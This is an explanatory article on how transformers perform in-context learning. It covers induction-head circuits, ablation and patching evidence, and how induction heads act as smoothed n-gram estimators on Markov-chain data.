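# How transformers learn from context: theories of in-context learning and induction heads, and what they say about model behaviour

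## In-context learning and how a transformer reads earlier tokens

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from material in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). One example is the prompt "Mrs Velnak opened the door. The visitor bowed to Mrs". The surname is invented, so the model cannot have learned in training that "Velnak" follows "Mrs". To continue correctly, it has to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what came after it. Another example is the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Peru: Lima, Egypt:". The right answer, "Cairo", is not in the prompt, so the model has to infer from the three pairs that the task is to name a capital, and then recall Egypt's capital from training.

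Researchers noticed in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention in 2020 with the much larger GPT-3. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, argues that understanding how it works is useful in practice because in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context.

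### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. The name "Velnak" would probably split into pieces such as "Vel" and "nak", so copying it takes two correct predictions in a row.

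The loss at a position measures how bad the model's prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.1 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

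Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table called the embedding. Each layer in turn then adds to this vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running total at each position the residual stream. They described it as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing itself. In GPT-3 the stream is 12,288 numbers wide and passes through 96 layers.

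Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads add information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) transforms what has accumulated at each position separately and adds the result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the feed-forward step as g(xW_in)W_out, where g is a simple non-linear function. This formula can be read as a memory in which the columns of W_in detect patterns in the stream and the rows of W_out are what the layer adds when a pattern is present. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

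Because every component adds its output, the logit for "Vel" is the sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation). Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head contributed directly to the logit for the right answer. This measurement leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers.

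### How an attention head reads earlier tokens

Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so anything the model takes from earlier tokens has to pass through attention. For a head at position i, with x_i for the residual stream there, the calculation is:

$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

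The matrix W_Q turns the current position's stream into a query, and W_K turns the stream at every position up to and including the current one into a key. The dot product of query and key is a match score, which the head divides by the square root of its width d_h (often 64 or 128). Softmax exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each exponential by their total, so that the weights a_ij add up to 1. If the scaled scores for three positions are 4, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the head reads almost entirely from the position with the highest score. W_V turns the stream at each position into a value, the head averages these values using the weights, and W_O converts the average into a vector that is added to the current position's stream.

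In this formula, the query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable, so one could retrain W_V and W_O to make a head move different information from the same places. The first half is easier to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot a head's attention weights and read them directly, whereas the value the head carries is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. A plot that shows a head attending from the second "Mrs" to "Vel" is therefore a good hint that the head copies the name, but does not establish it.

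### Two meanings of in-context learning

The phrase has two meanings in the literature, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, used "in-context learning" to mean succeeding at a task from examples in the prompt. They gave the model solved examples, typically 10 to 100 (as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens), followed by an unsolved one, and scored the completion. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The answers themselves came from training, and the examples raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, use the same meaning in their formal definition, where the model's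 answer is the candidate with the highest score given the examples and the query.

Whether a model learns anything new in such a test is a separate question. Brown and colleagues said that their terms did not specify whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. Usage has since changed, and according to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to learn a new task.

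The other meaning of in-context learning comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper was about how loss depends on model size, data and computing power. They plotted loss against a token's position in a context of 1,024 tokens and found that it fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position cut the loss by about the same proportion. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same general pattern in two small models, with higher loss on tokens that have less context before them.

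Some of this fall is a property of language. A reader 400 words into a recipe has a fairly good idea of what may come next. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured this effect in two collections of text and found that uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context grows. Even a perfect predictor would therefore do better late in a document than early. The falling curve shows that a model uses its context, but not how. A model might do well late in a novel because it has picked up the characters' names, and still fail on the country and capital pairs.

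Olsson and colleagues chose the falling-loss meaning because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they accepted that it fails to isolate specific behaviours. They condensed the curve into one number, the in-context learning score:

score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token), averaged over many texts

A model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th has a score of −0.4, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. Some papers reverse the sign, as Olsson and colleagues do when they report results. On that reversed scale, their models had less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning before a short window early in training and about 0.4 nats after it. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically assigns the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

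They chose the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily. A text's language and type are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token contexts they used. Other choices led to the same conclusions. Because the score is a difference, it can stay the same when the losses at both positions fall by the same amount. Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning it captures.

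### Copying, abstraction and knowledge in the weights

In a copying task, the answer appears in the prompt, while in an abstractive task the model has to produce an answer that does not. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which takes the distinction from work by Todd and colleagues, illustrates copying with the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is "pen". Copying can require some inference, since the model has to work out here that it should take the first word of each list. The country and capital prompt is abstractive because its answer, "Cairo", does not appear in it.

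The purest test of copying is a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, because knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict any of it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses this test on models with a built-in copying component. No model can predict the first half, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the average loss there cannot be lower than about 10.8 nats. In the second half, a model that copies perfectly would have a loss close to zero. The best-known circuit for this kind of copying is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

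In-weights learning, the counterpart of in-context learning, stores information in the model's parameters during training. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". A model without attention could learn that pair because it needs only the current token to make the prediction. To predict "Velnak" after "Mrs", however, a model has to get the name from the prompt. With the capitals prompt, the model gets the relation from the examples and the fact about Egypt from its weights. To measure in-context learning alone, researchers have to prevent the model from getting the answer from its weights, so many experiments use invented words, random tokens or arbitrary labels.

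### Finding out which parts matter

Ablation is one of the two main ways researchers test what a component does. They remove the component's output during a run of the model, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how the predictions change. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements as zeros, the component's average output over many other prompts, or its output on one other prompt.

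Patching copies a vector from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs the "Mrs Velnak" prompt, then a copy with "Dorrim" as the surname. The researcher saves one head's output at the last position of the Dorrim run and inserts it at the same place in the Velnak run. If the prediction shifts from "Vel" towards "Dor", that output carries information about which name to copy. Ferrando and colleagues show a patch to a feed-forward layer that changes a model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Researchers also patch in the other direction, from a run with an intact prompt into one with a corrupted prompt, to test whether a single component is enough to restore the right answer.

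Both methods can mislead. Replacing an output with zeros may push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, in which case a drop in performance reflects general damage. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one (self-repair), which can make an important head look dispensable. A good ablation study needs a comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing the single strongest induction head from several small open models, with 24 random heads as controls. Removing the induction head harmed copying significantly more than removing random heads did in three models (opt-125m, pythia-160m and pythia-410m), but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did about as much harm or more. The induction head therefore contributes to copying in some of these models, but other components clearly contribute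 too.

A model's behaviour after an ablation can be more informative than the size of the drop in its performance. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed heads that copy single tokens, and the models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The paraphrases preserved the meaning, which suggests that the models have a second route for copying it that does not depend on those heads.

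Correlation across training is weaker evidence than either method. Olsson and colleagues tracked models during training and found that induction heads appeared in the same window as a sharp improvement in the in-context learning score. This would happen if the heads caused the improvement, but also if something else caused both. They suggest that the model may learn to combine layers at that point, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. For large models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so two separate changes could easily fall between the same two snapshots. An ablation avoids much of this problem because it changes one component of a finished model and leaves the other weights alone. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, though none on their full-scale models.

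Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models despite having far fewer induction heads (4 versus 13 to 15 on sequences of 128 tokens). The number of induction heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies when another component can do the copying instead.

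### What a theory of in-context learning can explain

A theory of in-context learning may answer one or more of three questions: what the model computes, which circuit computes it, and why training produces that circuit. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. For the "Mrs Velnak" prompt, the model might raise the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared. To describe the circuit, a researcher would name the heads involved and trace what each one passes on. Training might produce this circuit because ordinary text repeats names so often that copying them lowers the loss.

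*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several interpretations of in-context learning, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression. These are mainly proposals about what the model computes, and two of them can predict the same output for every prompt anyone has tried. They may also be compatible with an explanation based on attention heads, since a circuit of heads could carry out something close to Bayesian inference.

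Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers study the computation by comparing a model's predictions with a formula over many prompts, the circuit by ablation and patching, and the origin by retraining on altered data. The question of origin arises because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people specify how a model learns but have to find out afterwards what it has learned.

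## The induction head, which finds an earlier match and copies what followed

Elhage and colleagues found the induction head by analysing a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Some heads in the second layer often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. The researchers identified the circuit described in this section by working out how the heads could do this before the token appeared. The circuit is now a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use it as a case study in their chapters on feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics.

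### The circuit on four tokens

In the sequence A B C A, each letter stands for a token. The model has to predict what follows the second A, and the only clue is that B followed the first. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction together.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. Position 2 then holds both its own token, B, and the previous token, A. The head writes the previous token's identity into different dimensions of the residual stream from those that hold the current token, so both remain readable.

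In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records, so the key at each position represents the token before that position. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Match score for A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
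| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight at position 2 is e⁵ divided by the sum of all four exponentials, or 148.4/151.4. The head therefore reads almost entirely from position 2. Its value and output matrices use the token at that position, B, to raise the logit of B.

The probability of B depends on the size of that increase. If the model would otherwise spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens, the logit of B has to rise by about 13 for its probability to reach 0.9. Several induction heads can each contribute part of this increase.

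Without the shift by one position, the head would compare the current token with the earlier tokens themselves, attend to position 1, and copy A instead of the token that followed it. When the current token has no earlier match, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attend to a special token at the start of the text, and this adds almost nothing to the prediction.

### How one head feeds another

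Composition means that one head's output becomes part of another head's input. The earlier output can enter through the later head's queries, keys or values. In the circuit above it enters through the keys. Write e_t for the embedding of token t, and mark the previous-token head's matrices with "prev". If that head attends only to the preceding position, the part of the match score that does the work is:

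$$\text{score}_{ij}\approx\frac{(e_{t_i}W_Q)\cdot(e_{t_{j-1}}W_V^{\text{prev}}W_O^{\text{prev}}W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here t_i is the current token and t_{j−1} is the token just before position j. The head matches correctly if this number is high when the two tokens are the same and low when they differ. A single attention layer is not enough, because without an earlier layer the key at position j could not depend on the preceding token.

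Composition through keys is easy to miss. A plot of the induction head's attention shows the second A attending to B, but not the information about the preceding token that produced the match. The previous-token head helps produce that match without directly raising the logit of B, so it would score low on a measure of direct contributions.

Some ablations also miss an induction head's dependence on a previous-token head. In the version that Olsson and colleagues mainly report, they removed a head's output but kept all attention patterns as they were in the intact model. If they remove a previous-token head this way, the induction head still attends to the right place, because its pattern comes from the earlier run. This method is suited to studying what information a head moves, but it cannot reveal which other heads that head relies on to find its match.

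GPT-2 seems to produce the same result with a different circuit, which uses queries and positions. On A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, 1, into the residual stream at position 4. The induction head's query matrix then moves that position forward by one, so the head attends to B at position 2. If the position vectors follow sine waves, moving forward one place is a rotation, which a matrix can perform. The earlier head can copy the position because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use position information only to form queries and keys, so no head can copy it from the stream.

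The final head's attention plot looks the same in both circuits, but patching could distinguish them. Before the second layer reads the crucial information, it sits at position 2 in the key version and at position 4 in the query version. Corrupting the first head's output at position 2 should therefore break the key version and leave the query version intact.

### Do the weights implement this circuit?

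Elhage and colleagues first tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the positions it predicted. They then multiplied out the heads' weight matrices to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table holds the match scores between tokens, and the other shows how much attending to any given token raises each token's logit. An induction head needs large positive numbers on the diagonal of both tables, where the row and column are for the same token.

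Such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect by eye, so the researchers summarised each one by its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to the sum of the table's diagonal entries. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the induction heads the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive. This is strong evidence of matching and copying on average, though a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

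The check is not circular, even though the researchers had picked these heads for their strong composition through keys. Strong composition could just as well have had the wrong sign, and it doesn't show whether a head copies.

The simple picture needed correction because a software bug had hidden some of the composition in the model. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

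Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well simple attention rules explain these heads, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models without feed-forward layers, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and compared the result with ablating the head. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that the previous-token head accounted for. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches (and otherwise to the start) recovered about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%, so about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed came from something other than these exact matches.

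### Two definitions

"Induction head" can mean a head that behaves in a certain way, or one whose weights implement a certain circuit. Elhage and colleagues used the name for a group of behaviours and mechanisms that occurred together. Olsson and colleagues defined it by behaviour because they needed a test that also worked in large models, where they could not analyse the weights. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token after the earlier match and raise that token's logit.

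They gave each requirement a score:

- **Prefix-matching score:** they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of a head's attention that went to the token after an earlier match. A head that always behaved as in the table above would score about 0.98.
- **Copying score:** they ran 25 random tokens, converted the head's output directly into logits, and measured how much of the total increase went to the token the head was attending to. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

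Random tokens rule out a simpler kind of copying that relies on learned associations between words. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens this way. Such a head might attend from "Mrs" to an earlier "Potter" because surnames often follow "Mrs" in the training data, even if "Mrs" has not appeared earlier in the text.

The behavioural and mechanistic definitions agree well in small models without feed-forward layers. There, the prefix-matching score tracks the eigenvalues of the matching table, and the copying score tracks those of the copying table. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer the heads in larger models, so a high score there shows that a head behaves like an induction head, but its mechanism must be inferred. Tom Lieberum found heads in GPT-2 models that pass the behavioural test. If these heads use the position-based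 circuit, a search of the weights for composition between previous-token heads and keys would miss them.

The behavioural definition also has no natural cut-off, since the scores form a continuum. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that 12 of the 128 heads in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model scored above 0.8 on prefix matching at some point in training. A lower threshold would have included more heads.

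### Hard cases

Some heads attend to the right token and then make it less likely. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each one's output with its average. Two of the ten suppressed the correct token. In a model whose training gave it no credit for predicting repeated phrases, the same test found that six of the ten did.

Such a head is not an induction head under either definition, because it fails the second half of the behavioural test and its weights implement only the matching half of the circuit. A study that identifies induction heads by prefix-matching score alone would therefore wrongly include heads that work against copying. In the model with altered training, this method would have mislabelled most of the top ten heads.

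Even untrained heads can show a matching pattern. The same researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This small effect suggests that once each position carries a record of the token before it, some heads match slightly by chance. A weak prefix-matching score is therefore poor evidence that training has built a copying circuit.

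Other heads pass the test on random tokens but behave differently on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe two in a model with 13 billion parameters. One helps with translation by attending, when given an English sentence and the start of its German version, to the English word whose translation comes next. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. The researchers suspect that later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction, and the copying score doesn't measure such indirect effects.

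The other head scores 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. The researchers tested it on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head sent about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, and it often skipped lines of a different type that shared a word.

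Both are induction heads by the behavioural definition, although the translation head only narrowly meets the copying requirement. It was unclear whether either met the mechanistic definition, because nobody had traced the weights behind them. These heads may do more than copy, since the behavioural test only shows what a head does on random tokens. Finding out what a head does in translation requires testing it on translation.

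### What the circuit explains by itself

This circuit can produce exact repetition. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the head matches it to the earlier "sat" and raises the probability of "on". Invented names work in the same way. In the "Mrs Velnak" example, the second "Mrs" leads to "Vel", and "Vel" leads to "nak". A programmer's made-up identifiers pose the same problem, because the model has to reproduce pieces that may never have appeared together in training. If two identifiers begin with the same piece, however, matching that one token cannot distinguish them, so the head needs to match more of the preceding text.

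Induction heads should also cause mistakes when a repeated token is followed by something new. Olsson and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted individual tokens from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel during training. As induction heads formed, the model became better at finishing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again.

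The circuit in its exact form cannot translate. Suppose the prompt contains "the largest temple" in English and then "der größte" in German, where the next word should be "Tempel". The word "größte" has not appeared before, so the head has nothing to match. Even if it attended to "temple", it would copy the English word.

An induction head that matches one token fails on a new rule for a different reason. In the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the current token is a colon, and "foil" followed the earlier colon. The head would therefore predict "foil", although the correct answer is "pen". In the capitals prompt, the three earlier colons are followed by Athens, Beijing and Lima. The head would divide its attention among them and make all three more likely. They are at least the right kind of answer, but the head would not make the correct one, Cairo, more likely.

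## Induction heads as estimators that count, match partially and smooth

Dividing attention among several earlier matches doesn't help an induction head with the capitals prompt, but it can help in many texts, where the mix of words that followed those matches is good evidence for the next word. If "cat" has followed "the" six times and "dog" has followed it three times, "cat" is the better guess. It is hard to tell how well a head uses such evidence on ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probability of the next word.

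### Why researchers use Markov chains

A Markov chain of order k is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the last k tokens. An order-1 chain needs a table of probabilities, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. Researchers generate the table themselves, so they can compare a model's predictions with the true probabilities.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a new random table of next-token probabilities for every training sequence, so their models had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With a limited set of tables, a model could memorise them instead. Most of their chains had only two or three symbols. They drew each row of the table from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of probabilities equally likely.

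The best possible prediction then has a simple formula. Suppose that token i has had a successor n_i times so far, that the successor was j on n_ij of those occasions, and that there are |V| symbols in all:

$$P(\text{next}=j\mid \text{current}=i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+|V|}$$

This prediction is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other method given the same sequence and the distribution the tables were drawn from can have a lower average loss. The formula adds one to the count of each possible continuation, a correction known as Laplace smoothing. In Edelman and colleagues' set-up, the first symbol also carries a little information about the table, which the formula leaves out, but the difference becomes negligible in longer sequences.

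### Sharp attention counts continuations

In the sequence a b a b a c a, from an alphabet of a, b and c, the current token is the last a. The previous-token head records at positions 2, 4 and 6 that the token before each was a. If the match score is high enough, the induction head gives each of these positions a third of its attention and almost nothing to the rest. The three positions contain b, b and c, so the head's output is two-thirds b and one-third c.

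These are the observed frequencies of each continuation. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, give the general formula:

$$P(m)=\frac{\text{number of times } m \text{ followed the current token}}{\text{number of times any token followed the current token}}$$

Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no feed-forward layers can compute these frequencies. They called the circuit a statistical induction head. Their construction treats the head's average directly as probabilities, whereas a real transformer passes its output through softmax. They report that linearly rescaling the average gets close to the best possible loss in practice.

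The trained two-layer models also came close to the optimum. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. A one-layer model never reached the right solution. On order-2 chains, models with three heads per layer approached the optimum, while models with one head per layer did no better than a predictor that uses only the last token.

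The optimal formula adds 1 to every count, so near-optimal loss does not prove that a model is counting exactly. In long sequences the two methods give almost the same probabilities. If b has followed a in 200 cases out of 300, exact counting gives b 0.667 and the optimal formula (with three symbols) gives it 0.663. They differ much more in the seven-token example, where exact counting gives b 2/3, c 1/3 and a 0, while the optimal formula gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the next token were another a, exact counting would have an infinite loss. Nichani and colleagues had to add a small constant to their model's predictions to avoid this.

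The problem gets worse when the next token depends on more of the context. An order-2 chain with five symbols has 25 two-token contexts, and a sequence of 32 tokens contains 30 transitions, so each context occurs only a little more than once on average. A language model's vocabulary allows billions of possible pairs, so exact matches are often too rare for counting to work.

### Partial matches as evidence

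D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, asked what the same circuit computes when its attention is less sharp. Their construction for order-k chains has two layers:

- **Copying:** the first layer has k heads. One copies the token one place back, another the token two places back, and so on. Each position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it.
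- **Matching:** the second layer has one head. It compares the last k tokens of the sequence with the k tokens before each earlier position, place by place. A match on the most recent token adds β₁ to the score, a match one place further back adds β₂, and so on.

Softmax exponentiates these scores, so each additional match multiplies a position's weight. If e^β is 9 for both places in an order-2 chain, a position gets a weight of 81 when both tokens match, 9 when only one does and 1 when neither does. The head then averages the tokens at all these positions. If w_j is the weight of position j, the predicted probability of token m is:

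$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{j} w_j\,[x_j=m]}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{j} w_j}\qquad w_j=\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{matching at}\ j}\beta_r\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 if the token at position j is m, and 0 otherwise. The sums leave out the first few positions, which have fewer than k tokens before them. κ is the score of a special token at the start of the sequence. Without such a token, both terms with e^κ disappear.

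In the order-1 example, take e^β = 9 and no start token. The head can use positions 2 to 7:

| Position | Token before | Token here | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | 9 |
| 3 | b | a | 1 |
| 4 | a | b | 9 |
| 5 | b | a | 1 |
| 6 | a | c | 9 |
| 7 | c | a | 1 |

The weights add up to 30. Token *b* has 18 of that total, *c* has 9 and *a* has 3, so their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Although *a* has never followed itself in this sequence, it gets some probability because it is common elsewhere.

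### A mixture of shorter and longer contexts

The same prediction can be read as a mixture of two others. Each weight of 9 is the 1 that every position gets plus the 8 that the match adds. The six 1s give a prediction that ignores the current token and reflects only how common each symbol is (1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c). The three 8s give the exact-counting prediction. The 1s total 6 and the 8s total 24, so the mixture is 20% of the first prediction and 80% of the second. For b, this comes to 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.6, as before.

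For order 2, the weight of 81 splits into 1 + 8 + 8 + 64. The 1 applies whatever the context, an 8 is added for each of the two tokens that matches, and the 64 is added when both match. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the weight splits this way for any order if all the β values are equal.

Statistical language models used similar mixtures decades before transformers because they had the same problem with rare contexts. In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the prediction is a weighted average of the frequencies after contexts of different lengths, with the same weights for every prediction. The induction head's weights depend on how many matches it finds. If only one of the six positions in the example had matched, the exact-counting prediction's share would have fallen from 80% to 57% (8 out of 14), and with no matches it would have been zero. The head therefore falls back on shorter contexts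 without a separate rule. As β increases, this becomes more like Katz back-off, which uses the longest context it has seen and ignores shorter ones.

The older methods also shorten the context only by dropping its earliest words first. After "red cat", they can use what followed "cat" on its own. An induction head can also use what followed any other two-word sequence starting with "red", because it scores each place separately.

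### The start token as a pseudo-count

Language models often place a special token at the beginning of every text. In the earlier account of induction heads, a head attends to this token when it finds no match. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the token can also improve the prediction when there are matches.

In their construction, the start token's vector contains equal parts of every symbol, and its score κ is the same for every sequence. Attention to it therefore spreads some probability evenly over the alphabet. To add a pseudo-count of α to each symbol, κ has to equal kβ + ln(α|V|). As β becomes very large, partial matches stop counting and the prediction approaches:

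$$P(m)=\frac{\text{count of } m \text{ after this context}+\alpha}{\text{count of this context}+\alpha|V|}$$

With α = 1 this is Laplace smoothing, the best possible prediction for the uniform prior. In the example, the start token counts for as much as three exact matches, one for each symbol, so it takes half of the head's attention. The probabilities are (2 + 1)/6 for b, (1 + 1)/6 for c and (0 + 1)/6 for a. The start token's share falls as evidence accumulates, as it should, and after 30 exact matches it would be only 3/33, or about 9%.

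The two mechanisms can also work together. The last row of this table keeps e^β at 9 and sets e^κ to 27:

| Method | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Partial matches, no start token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sharp matching, pseudo-count of 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Partial matches and start token | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

More smoothing is not always better. For the uniform prior the third row is optimal, and the fourth moves too much probability to a.

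Without a start token, partial matches can only approximate this optimum, because they favour symbols that are common in the sequence instead of treating all symbols alike. The right value of β also increases with sequence length, because a longer sequence has more non-matching positions and their combined weight has to be limited. For an order-1 chain of length T, D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation e^β = 1 + (T − 2)/(α|V|). With three symbols and α = 1, e^β is about 2.7 for the seven-token example and 101 for a sequence of 302 tokens.

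### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on order-2 chains with five symbols, using two kinds of random table. With the independent prior, they drew the probabilities for each two-token context separately, so the probabilities for one context give no information about those for another. With the hierarchical prior, contexts that end in the same token have similar probabilities, so what followed "b a" is useful evidence about what will follow "c a".

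They compared three kinds of two-layer model:

- **Constructed:** they set the weights by hand according to the theory, and either calculated the match weights or trained only those.
- **Disentangled:** they trained a transformer without feed-forward layers in which each head's output is appended to the residual stream instead of added to it. This keeps every output separately readable. Nichani and colleagues had proved that such models are equivalent to ordinary attention-only transformers.
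- **Standard:** they trained an ordinary small transformer, with a residual stream 64 numbers wide, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation.

The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is a model's extra loss compared with a predictor that uses those probabilities.

With the independent prior and no start token, the constructed model with β = 100 behaved like exact counting and did badly on short sequences. Setting β by the formula based on sequence length brought its predictions close to the optimum, and trained transformers also came close. With a start token, the constructed model was nearly optimal even at β = 100, and trained models again matched it.

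Pseudo-counts alone are not optimal for the hierarchical prior, because they ignore information from similar contexts. All three kinds of model performed about equally well with this prior, and clearly better than every fixed pseudo-count the researchers tried. The constructed model did so with only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, which is good evidence that soft matching accounts for most of what the fully trained transformers gained from context on this task.

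Different circuits could produce similar predictions, so the researchers also examined attention patterns and weights. In all three models trained on the hierarchical task, one first-layer head copied the token one place back and another copied the token two places back. The second layer attended mostly to full matches but also to partial ones, even when a start token was available. With the independent prior and a start token, it attended to full matches and the start token instead, as the theory predicts.

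The models trained on the hierarchical task also learned a larger β₁ than β₂, so a match on the most recent token counted for more. This makes sense because contexts have related probabilities when they share their most recent token. The optimal settings are unknown for both priors, so the learned values may not be the best ones.

Some of the agreement with the theory came from the experimental setup. In the model trained without a start token, whose weights the researchers display, they initialized the first-layer heads to copy the right tokens, although training could change them. In the experiments with a start token, they fixed its vector to the neutral mixture that the theory requires. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether training settles on the predicted matching rule than about whether it would find every part of the circuit unaided.

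### Learning which earlier position matters

The relevant tokens are the most recent ones in all these chains, but not in every sequence. In a prompt made of questions and answers, for example, each answer depends on its question, but the next question may be unrelated to the previous answer.

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The pattern of dependencies was the same for every sequence, but each sequence had a new table of probabilities. The first layer learned the pattern, so each position attended to its parent and stored that token. The second layer then found positions whose parent token matched the current token and averaged the tokens at those positions. When every token's parent is the token just before it, the first layer acts as a previous-token head.

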